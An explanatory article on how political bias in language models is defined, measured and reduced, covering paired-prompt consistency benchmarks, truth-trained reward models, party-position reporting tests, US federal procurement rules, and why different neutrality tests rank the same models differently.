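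Another model grades the answers on two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it judges how differently the two answers in a pair treat their subjects. For Helpfulness Consistency, it grades how helpful each answer is. Both scores are needed because a model that hedges everything equally does well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while one that eagerly adopts whatever view the prompt requests does the reverse.

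| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

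The results for Claude Opus 4.7 show why one score is not enough. When Phan and colleagues added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's Sentiment Consistency rose to 50.8% but its Helpfulness Consistency fell to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed.

The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is slightly misleading, because the score averages individual answers. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helped the left and always refused the right would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped everyone.

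### Training for consistency

The last row of the table shows the result of a training method that used about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a position or person was, and the model earned more for substantial answers and lost points for refusing or hedging. The other half simply asked about a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The same model then judged where each new answer fell between those two and how helpful it was. Multiplying the two rewards gave the total:

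| Answer | Reward for balance | Reward for help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavily slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These numbers reflect a value judgement, since a helpful answer with a slight slant scores higher than a balanced but evasive one. Someone who worried more about political influence than about unhelpfulness would reverse that order.

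The final grading used GPT-5.5, a different judge from the one used in training, so the trained model had not merely learned to match its grader's preferences. With three other models as judges, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency was between 45.2% and 59.8%, still the highest of any model tested. Using models as judges remains a weakness. When Zhang and colleagues had the four models in their news study label articles as left, right or centre, most pairs of models differed significantly in the kinds of mistakes they made.

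Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one of Gemini's two slanted answers was more slanted than the other, the trained model would learn an off-centre balance. They tested only single questions, mostly about American and other Western politics. But a small model improved greatly on both scores at once, which is good evidence that much of this unevenness can be avoided.

### Is bias just inconsistency?

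The study assumes that bias is inconsistency. Phan and colleagues point out that someone who hates cats may not be biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. He may be fair between cats and dogs, but he is not neutral about animals. Similarly, an assistant that attacked Islam and Christianity equally would be consistent between them but would favour atheism over both. The 50 pairs include atheism and evangelicalism, which might reveal this preference, but no list of pairs can cover every outlook.

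Unequal treatment can also be justified. For example, if either veganism or the carnivore diet has better evidence for its health benefits, an honest answer about the other needs more caveats. The list of 38 techniques accounts for this by including false balance, which means presenting unequal arguments as equal. But a judge can't spot false balance by checking for consistency, because that requires assessing which arguments are better.

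The premise is easiest to apply when a model breaks a rule it has stated itself. GPT-5.5 refused to write a blanket attack on "any religion" and then wrote something very close to one on Christianity. Readers can see the problem without a theory of how Christianity compares with other religions.

### Who decides that two topics are counterparts?

The researchers chose the pairs by hand, as recognisable counterparts in American and Western politics. They labelled Islam the left-wing subject and Christianity the right-wing one, although many Muslims hold conservative views and a Pakistani reader might reverse the labels. A developer might also argue for treating Islam more gently in the United States, where Muslims are a small minority and hostile writing could expose them to more harm. A consistency score cannot show that this moral argument for unequal treatment is wrong.

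Some of the test's paired requests are poorly matched. One pair consists of a request to argue that systemic racism is good and a request to argue that rugged individualism is good. Many conservatives admire rugged individualism, but people on the left who talk about systemic racism are condemning it, so a model could reasonably help with one request and not the other.

The names of the subjects can be loaded too. In one pair, the left-wing subject is called "gun control", which the American Economic Association lists as a Republican phrase, while its counterpart has the more appealing name "Second Amendment rights". The list of techniques also favors one side on one of the test's subjects. It treats giving weight to group identity in hiring or admissions as bias, on the grounds that such decisions should rest on merit, which supporters of affirmative action dispute.

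These faults make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they don't fully explain the low scores. Each pair of subjects accounts for 2% of the total. Even if GPT-5.5 had wrongly received no marks on ten badly matched pairs, giving it full marks on them would raise its Sentiment Consistency only from 38% to 58%. A developer could improve the test by having people from each side propose the counterparts.

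### Wording that more people accept

Although no wording is free of values, some wordings are acceptable to more sides than others. Suppose a developer asks 100 supporters of stricter immigration rules and 100 advocates for immigrants which terms they would accept in a fair answer:

| Term | Supporters of stricter rules | Immigrants' advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal alien | 90 | 5 |
| Undocumented immigrant | 20 | 90 |
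| Immigrant living in the country without legal permission | 70 | 75 |

Nobody prefers the third term, but most people on each side can accept it. It also indicates the legal status that "immigrant" alone leaves out. However, it is long, and a user who asks for a headline won't want eight words where two would do. The assistant could use the full term once and then write "these immigrants".

A developer who treats broad acceptance as a reason to use a term is still making a value judgement, and has to justify it. The compromise is also harder for some people to accept than for others. Someone who thinks "illegal" expresses a judgement every honest speaker should make will see the longer phrase as a concession to the other side, even if most people who share his politics accept it.

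## Reporting facts that favour one political side

Careful wording cannot settle a factual dispute. If the evidence supports one party's claim, an assistant that reports this will look partisan to the other party's supporters, but presenting both parties' claims as equally likely misleads everyone who asks.

### Equal space and equal standards

Both the left and the right have facts they would rather not hear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that human activity has unequivocally warmed the planet, which contradicts conservatives who blame natural cycles. Many on the left support rent control, but the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian reported in 2019 that after San Francisco extended it to more buildings in 1994, the landlords affected cut their supply of rental housing by 15%. The economists concluded that this probably raised rents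 across the city.

If a user asks whether people are causing global warming, and the assistant gives one paragraph to the scientists' conclusion and another of the same length to natural cycles, the answer creates false balance. Each paragraph may accurately report what somebody believes, but the equal space can lead a reader to think the two views have roughly equal support.

An assistant can avoid false balance and still treat the parties alike if it requires equally strong evidence for a claim whichever party the claim helps, instead of giving each party the same space. It would then plainly state the cause of global warming and the San Francisco result, adding that one city's experience does not show what every form of rent control does. It would be applying two standards if it added "economists disagree" to the rent control answer but left a similar doubt out of an answer that helped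 the left.

### Training a model to prefer true statements

If Thilo Hagendorff is right that an honest assistant must lean left, training a model only on facts should move it left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They built reward models, which score answers during preference training, from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models.

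Researchers trained language models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones. They trained a separate model of each size on each of four collections: science questions, facts about entities from Wikipedia, questions that often lead models into common errors, and simple facts written by other models. Each of the 12 resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

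In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further. But the gap varied a lot by topic. Adding the study's coefficient for political lean to its adjustment for each topic gives these differences:

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
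| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The scores have no natural unit, so the figures are useful only for comparing topics. The models showed almost no gap on the minimum wage and preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty.

One possible cause of the lean was political content hidden among the facts. Fulay and colleagues searched for it with a list of keywords and read the results. About 2% of the collection of tempting questions was political, as was less than 1% of each of the other collections. One science question, for example, asked what was mainly to blame for recent global warming and gave "human actions" as the answer. The researchers removed the political items they found before training the models, so those items cannot explain the lean, though the keyword search may have missed others.

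Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to respond to writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a model could penalise both for that word without learning anything about truth. A simple program that looked only at short runs of words showed a similar lean on the model-written facts, but not on the other three collections. They did not determine the cause.

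Many of the political statements are not factual claims, so the results do not show that the left is right more often. One pair, for example, sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against the view that abortion takes a human life and should be illegal, and science questions cannot establish which is correct. The models must have been using associations between political statements and whatever they had learned to reward.

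Those associations may have come from pretraining, since Pythia's corpus contained more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. They could also have come from the test statements, all of which GPT-3.5 wrote. Another model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average of only 0.65 of being conservative. The right-leaning statements may therefore have been less typical of what conservatives write.

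Gaebler and colleagues have since moved three models politically to the right with little effect on their harmfulness. They did not measure accuracy, so a developer correcting a lean this way would still need to check that the model had not become less truthful.

### Why an even rule can have uneven results

Social media companies faced the same problem before AI developers did. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden's to have their accounts suspended.

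The same users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, so what looks like bias could result from a rule that never mentions politics. Suppose Twitter had suspended everyone who posted five links to such sites, and 200 of 1,000 Trump supporters had done so compared with 50 of 1,000 Biden supporters. Trump supporters would then have been four times as likely to be suspended.

Reason's account of the study raised the objection that somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation. If liberal fact-checkers rate the sites, the rule may contain the bias it is supposed to prevent. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from politically balanced groups and from groups made up only of Republicans. Conservative users still shared more links to sites that these groups considered untrustworthy. Similar patterns appeared in data from 16 countries.

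*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) reports a compatible result from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users assess misleading posts. But liberals exposed to hardline liberal content also see more misinformation, according to *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives*.

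None of this proves that Twitter enforced its rules fairly. According to MIT Sloan's (2024) summary of the research, unequal sanctions are not in themselves evidence of a biased policy. To find out whether there was also bias, researchers would have to compare how Twitter treated users who had shared similar links.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that corrects false claims in users' questions. Suppose supporters of party A and party B each ask 100 questions, and 20 of A's contain a false claim but 10 of B's do. If the assistant corrects every false claim, it corrects A's supporters twice as often. A tester who counts corrections will find a slant against party A, while one who checks what share of each side's false claims were corrected will find 100% for both. If the assistant had corrected all 20 of A's but 5 of B's, the second tester would have found 100% for A and 50% for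 B, which is a double standard.

But the developer still chose which fault to correct. An assistant that corrected false claims but ignored insults would affect the parties differently from one that did the reverse, even though each would apply its rule equally to every party.

### Reporting what the parties stand for

Some political questions have answers that all parties should be able to accept, such as what each party's policy is. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck et al., 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash answered such questions about the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Each model got the name of a party, a policy statement and a passage explaining the party's position. Some versions of the test left out the passage, made it vague, or added a second passage that contradicted it.

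Three other models scored each answer on faithfulness to the passage, impartiality, and calibration (whether its confidence matched the evidence). In the German test, the average score was 98% for impartiality but only 85% for calibration.

With clear passages, scores for individual German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the evidence was poor, and came mainly from calibration and faithfulness. For example, when there was no passage, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties, because it more often answered from memory. GPT-5.4 never answered without a passage, while Claude and Qwen usually flagged the missing evidence and then answered anyway.

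When the models answered from memory, Claude matched the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen 79%. Peters and colleagues still count these answers as failures because nothing in the supplied evidence supported them, and a party may change its policy after a model's training ends. A voter might prefer a correct answer from memory to none, so counting these answers as failures is partly a judgement about what an assistant owes its users.

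The results suggest that a developer could narrow many of these gaps without defining neutrality. If the assistant misstates a party's position, that party can fairly complain even if the answer never praises or criticises anyone. Better handling of evidence would correct such errors.

The models' one problem with impartiality was that they tended to soften the parties' language, most noticeably that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. If a party says that the government has "betrayed" pensioners and the assistant reports that the party "has concerns about pension policy", the report sounds more neutral but is less accurate, and it makes the party seem closer to the centre than it is. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", results improved most for the AfD, so the models were probably reacting partly to its name.

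This finding needs some caution because the judges agreed less about softening than about the other kinds of partiality, no human checked their verdicts, and the researchers had used a model to rewrite the original passages, which made some of the language stronger. In the German test, hiding party names and having the models answer in English each narrowed the differences in softening between parties. Only the effect of answering in English reappeared in the Dutch test, at half the strength.

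### What US federal agencies have to buy

The US government has tried to require both accuracy and neutrality. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", says models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

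The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of such a dogma. It also says that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

An accurate picture would have satisfied both principles in one of the order's own examples, where an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's Founding Fathers in its images. A model can also satisfy both when it reports a fact that helps one party, because the neutrality principle is mostly about what developers intend. A developer whose model reports the San Francisco study has not manipulated anything, even if opponents of rent control benefit.

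Under the order, an official has to decide which statements are ideological. The order's account of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers treat equally qualified Black and white applicants differently is a factual question, but a truthful answer may have to discuss one of those concepts. If an official treats any use of that concept as dogma, a supplier cannot satisfy both principles. The Brennan Center (2025) objected that agencies would hold companies to the agencies' own definitions of truth and neutrality.

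In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask suppliers for documents that include an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of answers to paired political prompts.

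OMB sets no pass mark for these tests and does not say which of the principles comes first if they conflict. A paired test could create a conflict by rewarding a model for giving two opposing claims the same support, because a model that follows the evidence would then lose marks whenever one claim is better supported. Hickok (2026) also criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

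By late 2026, agencies were putting the rules into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had proposed a strict clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the clause would have required suppliers to "ensure" compliance with both principles and allowed the government to test models against undisclosed benchmarks.

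The version that took effect on 19 October is much weaker. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it drops the ban on partisan judgements and calls for suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that leaves officials plenty of discretion.

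The Pentagon kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October calls compliance with the order and the budget office's guidance mandatory, and gives officials model contract wording. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

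### From a fact to a recommendation

An assistant can avoid much of the conflict by separating what the evidence shows from what anyone should do about it. The San Francisco study also found that rent control helped existing tenants to stay in the city. An argument from the study to a policy might therefore run:

1. Rent control helped existing tenants to stay.
2. It reduced the supply of rental housing and probably raised rents for others.
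3. Protecting existing tenants matters less than keeping rents down for people who move later.
4. Therefore the city should not have extended rent control.

The first two steps are findings, while the third is a value judgement. Someone who judges differently can accept both findings and still reach the opposite conclusion. The assistant can state the findings and explain that the decision depends on how much weight the user gives each group, without making that judgement itself. A tenants' campaigner may dislike the second finding and a landlord the first, but neither has to accept the other's politics to accept the answer.

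Whether a government should tax petrol depends not only on the fact that people are warming the planet, but also on how much the tax would reduce emissions, who would pay, and how much people today owe to future generations. An assistant can be firm about the cause of warming and still treat the tax as contested.

The separation is less effective when the assistant has to choose which facts to report. Most readers will think better of rent control if it gives only the first finding about San Francisco, and worse if it gives only the second. The assistant can easily include both when one study reports them, but a short answer has no room for all the other facts about rent control, such as its effects on repairs, landlords' incomes and how often people move for work. Someone who objects that owners have a right to set their own rents may think that right matters more than any of these facts.

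The user's question narrows down which facts the assistant should report, but doesn't fully determine them. Suppose she asks only whether rent control reduced the supply of housing in San Francisco. "Yes, by 15% among the landlords affected" is accurate and direct, but she may conclude from this one drawback that the whole policy was bad. If the assistant adds that existing tenants benefited, a conservative may suspect it of softening an inconvenient fact.

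A developer can at least require the same treatment for facts that help the other side. If the assistant adds the benefits of rent control without being asked, it should also mention the costs of cutting emissions when a user asks only what causes global warming. But many people would find the point about costs irrelevant or even distracting. Whether the two cases are alike depends on what a user needs to know to make a good decision, and people with different values will disagree about that.

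## Testing how neutral a finished model is

After deciding how an assistant should handle facts, wording and refusals, a developer still has to check that the finished model behaves that way, and a buyer has to decide whether to believe the developer. Researchers have devised many tests for this, based on different definitions of neutrality. For example, an assistant might answer "Support" when a survey makes it choose a side on raising the minimum wage, but write equally good leaflets for both sides and leave its users' opinions unchanged. Researchers would be right to report a slant from the survey, no slant from a comparison of the leaflets, and no effect from an experiment on the users.

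### Questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model an opinion survey and treat the middle of some group's views as neutral. The survey can measure more than a single left–right scale. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a test that gave several chatbots statements from Danish candidate questionnaires and scored the chatbots on two dimensions, one economic and one running from libertarian to authoritarian.

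How neutral a model appears depends heavily on the group it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues, who used a voter survey to compare base and tuned models, also had 43 finished models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as judges, and answer 46 policy questions as voters. Every model fell on the Democrats' side of the voters' scale, but on the main scale for Congress the models were spread across the gap between the two parties.

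Even the models' ranking from liberal to conservative changed between the two tests, so a company could truthfully advertise either result. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when it voted on bills and one of the most liberal when it answered as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse.

Rewording the survey's instructions changed the models' answers less. Agreement between versions averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, 0.7 means that 85% of the answers stay the same. But when the instructions told the models to answer as a language model instead of a voter, several refused to take a position. A forced choice between "Support" and "Oppose" can therefore reveal a slant that users of those models would rarely see.

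### Moderate averages

Finished models, like base models, can score near the middle of a scale because their liberal and conservative answers cancel out. Someone who asks such a model only about policing may get a conservative answer every time. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all the models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

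To measure how mixed each set of answers was, they scored every conservative answer +1 and every liberal one −1, then calculated the variance. If p is the share of conservative answers, the variance is:

4 × p × (1 − p)

An even split of answers between the two sides scores 1, and answers that all lean the same way score 0. The models averaged 0.60, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). A model scores 0.60 if about 18% of its answers go against its usual side, and 0.79 if about 27% do.

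This measure cannot distinguish a model with a moderate view of police funding from one with a strong view, because the survey allowed only two answers. Free-form answers avoid this problem, so the researchers also gave five newer models 1,019 political questions that people had asked older versions of ChatGPT. Three other models then judged the answers.

Grok 4.1 Fast looked the most balanced of the five models on average. Its liberal answers outnumbered its conservative ones by 7 percentage points, compared with 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the judges called only 66% of Grok's answers neutral, compared with 80% of Claude's. Grok gave more liberal answers and more conservative ones than Claude did, including conservative answers on military topics and surveillance. The judges agreed only modestly (kappa 0.38), and each came from a company that also had a model in the comparison.

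### Thirty words on American policy

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models about disputed policies and classified their arguments as left-leaning or right-leaning. It counted an answer with arguments from both sides as balanced. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the newspaper queried the models through the developer interface and limited each answer to 30 words.

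The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Business Today reports that Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33%, and both in 27%.

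The test was probably small. GPT-5.5 gave exclusively right-leaning arguments once, which came to about 3% of its answers, so it must have answered about 30 questions. If Grok answered the same number, the gap between its left-only and right-only answers was just two. GPT-5.5's result is too lopsided to be explained by the small sample.

The word limit does not explain it either, since both sides can fit in 20 words: "Supporters say a higher minimum wage lifts poor families' incomes, while opponents say it eliminates jobs and overrides private agreements." But the limit probably made some models look more one-sided than they usually are, because a model that normally gives its main answer first and the objections in a later paragraph could not write that later paragraph.

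The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer is not always a good one. For example, one question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The test gives credit for including this argument, though many readers would consider it false balance.

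### Longer texts about Swedish policy

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. It paired each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voting guides, with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each pairing had three versions, which presented the proposal as a good idea, a bad idea, or neither. This gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each resulting text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal.

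For 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of GPT's texts were neutral when the prompt did not describe the proposal as good or bad. The count was 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9 for Grok 4.3.

However, Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as their example of a neutral prompt. A model that responds with a one-sided essay in favour has done what the user asked. This may be why no model produced mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. GPT's neutrality could partly be a reluctance to argue a case, which is a fault in a writing assistant. The researchers also warn that a supportive text is not necessarily left-wing, because some of the proposals came from the right.

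The study therefore compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference in closeness remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence that the models do not support any party.

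That conclusion is reasonable, but closeness is hard to interpret. The researchers scored each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, gave each model an average score between −2 and +2, and measured the gap between the two scores. A model that scored 0 on everything would be 1 point away from any party that mildly agreed or disagreed, and 2 points from any party that felt strongly. It would therefore seem closest to whichever party had answered most mildly, regardless of what that party believed. GPT is not far from this case, because its texts were mostly neutral.

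The averages hide some strong positions here too. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok produced 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral ones, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was:

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

This suggests mild opposition, but 31 of the 74 texts were completely one-sided. The other models averaged +0.83. Grok also scored well to the right of them on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, at +1.22 against their average of −0.03.

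Gemini's labels should be treated with some caution because the researchers released the study before completing a check in which two people would label 540 texts.

### Matched requests

Researchers can test neutrality of procedure by giving a model pairs of matched requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 American political topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

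Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These scores are much higher than those in the Post test, mainly because many of this test's prompts tell the model which side to argue, and models usually comply. In the Swedish study, the models followed instructions to argue against a proposal in 97% to 99% of cases, and to argue for one in 83% to 93%. An assistant can therefore argue either side well when asked and still favor one side when not told which to take.

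The result also depends on how strict the grading is. Anthropic acknowledges that a model is less likely to pass when the test examines more aspects of its answers, and says it chose a compromise. When Phan and colleagues compared the sentiment of matched answers, leading models scored only 25% to 47%.

Anthropic tested its own product and used its own model as the grader, which is a reason for suspicion. It also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual system instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the comparison was not entirely equal. However, Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and two competitors' models scored higher than Claude. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

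The two graders disagreed because they applied the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when one answer in a pair only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair, while Claude marked it as a fail.

Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so a matched test also needs to show how much difference is normal. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used control groups for this. It described invented violations of international law, such as war crimes, and swapped the aggressor and target countries. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, and defend each side. Some pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The controls were pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and fictional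 pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

A judge scored the difference between the two answers in each pair from 0 to 15. All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension more unevenly than the controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Qwen3.5-122B had the widest gap, scoring 4.96 for countries in conflict or tension, which implies 2.85 for the controls. More than half of its score therefore had nothing to do with real disputes, but without controls the whole 4.96 would have counted as bias.

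For some models, much of the gap came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The facts in each pair were identical, so differences in the countries' conduct cannot explain this. Conduct is harder to rule out as an explanation when researchers ask about real leaders, as Meta's Oversight Board did. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that the board's study found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

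### Where AI judges put the centre

Many of these tests use one model to judge another, so a judge with a misplaced idea of the centre would distort the results. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, checked for this by giving three AI judges a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. On a scale from −100 (fully right) to 100 (fully left), the average scores were:

| Control answer | Average score |
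|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges could tell the answers apart, but they rated the balanced one left of centre. They gave it very similar scores, so averaging the scores did not correct the error. Similarly, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

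In 20 of the benchmark's role-play scenarios, seven of eight models scored between +24.8 and +38.6, and Grok scored −7.8. If the balanced control answer's score is used as the midpoint instead of zero, the seven still lean left, but only by about 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. One control answer is a weak basis for this correction, which also depends on the idea of the centre held by whoever judged that answer balanced.

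A judge's misplaced centre matters less in a matched test. If the judge places both answers in a pair 15 points too far left, the gap between them stays the same. But the gap is distorted if the judge is harsher on one side's arguments than on the other's.

### A developer's own standard

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) judged answers against the company's own rules for ChatGPT. The test used about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

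Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal wording affected the answers more than charged conservative wording did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour did not score zero.

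The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If only one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all responses would mean that 10% of the political ones were biased. The figure indicates how often an average user encounters political bias, but a newspaper that wanted an assistant for its politics desk would need the rate among political responses.

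### Ratings by users of both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, without saying which model wrote each one. The participants compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 assessments. On this test, a model is neutral if people do not perceive a slant.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They considered Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

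Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a model's answer on the death penalty that users rated as left-leaning. The answer said that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows the value of human life, but it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Such instructions made answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans.

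This method's main strength is that raters from both parties agreed. Republicans might have called an answer left-wing just because they disliked it, but Democrats, who had no such motive, saw a left-wing slant too. Still, ratings don't show whether an answer is slanted or is accurate and happens to help one party, and a reader who has never heard of an argument will not notice that it is missing. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans are also weak evidence of how an answer treats views that neither party holds.

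### Why the verdicts differ

The table gives four results for the same or related models. Higher percentages mean more balance or neutrality on that test, but they measure different things, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched requests, even-handed pairs | 89% (GPT-5) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 96% (Grok 4) | Not tested |
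| 30-word answers, both sides given | 17% (GPT-5.5) | 93% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 27% (Grok 4.3) | At most 30% (V4 Pro) |
| Swedish texts, proposals with mostly neutral texts | 72% (GPT Chat Latest) | 40% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 29% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8% (Grok 4.3) | 10% (V4 Pro) |
| Real questions, answers judged neutral | 81% (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | Not tested | 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 66% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 79% (V4 Flash) |

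OpenAI's model ranked last in the test with 30-word answers and first in the test with Swedish texts. The tests used different versions of the model, which may behave differently, so part of the gap could come from the model rather than the tests. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested in the same version both times, and both did badly on measures of balance in each test.

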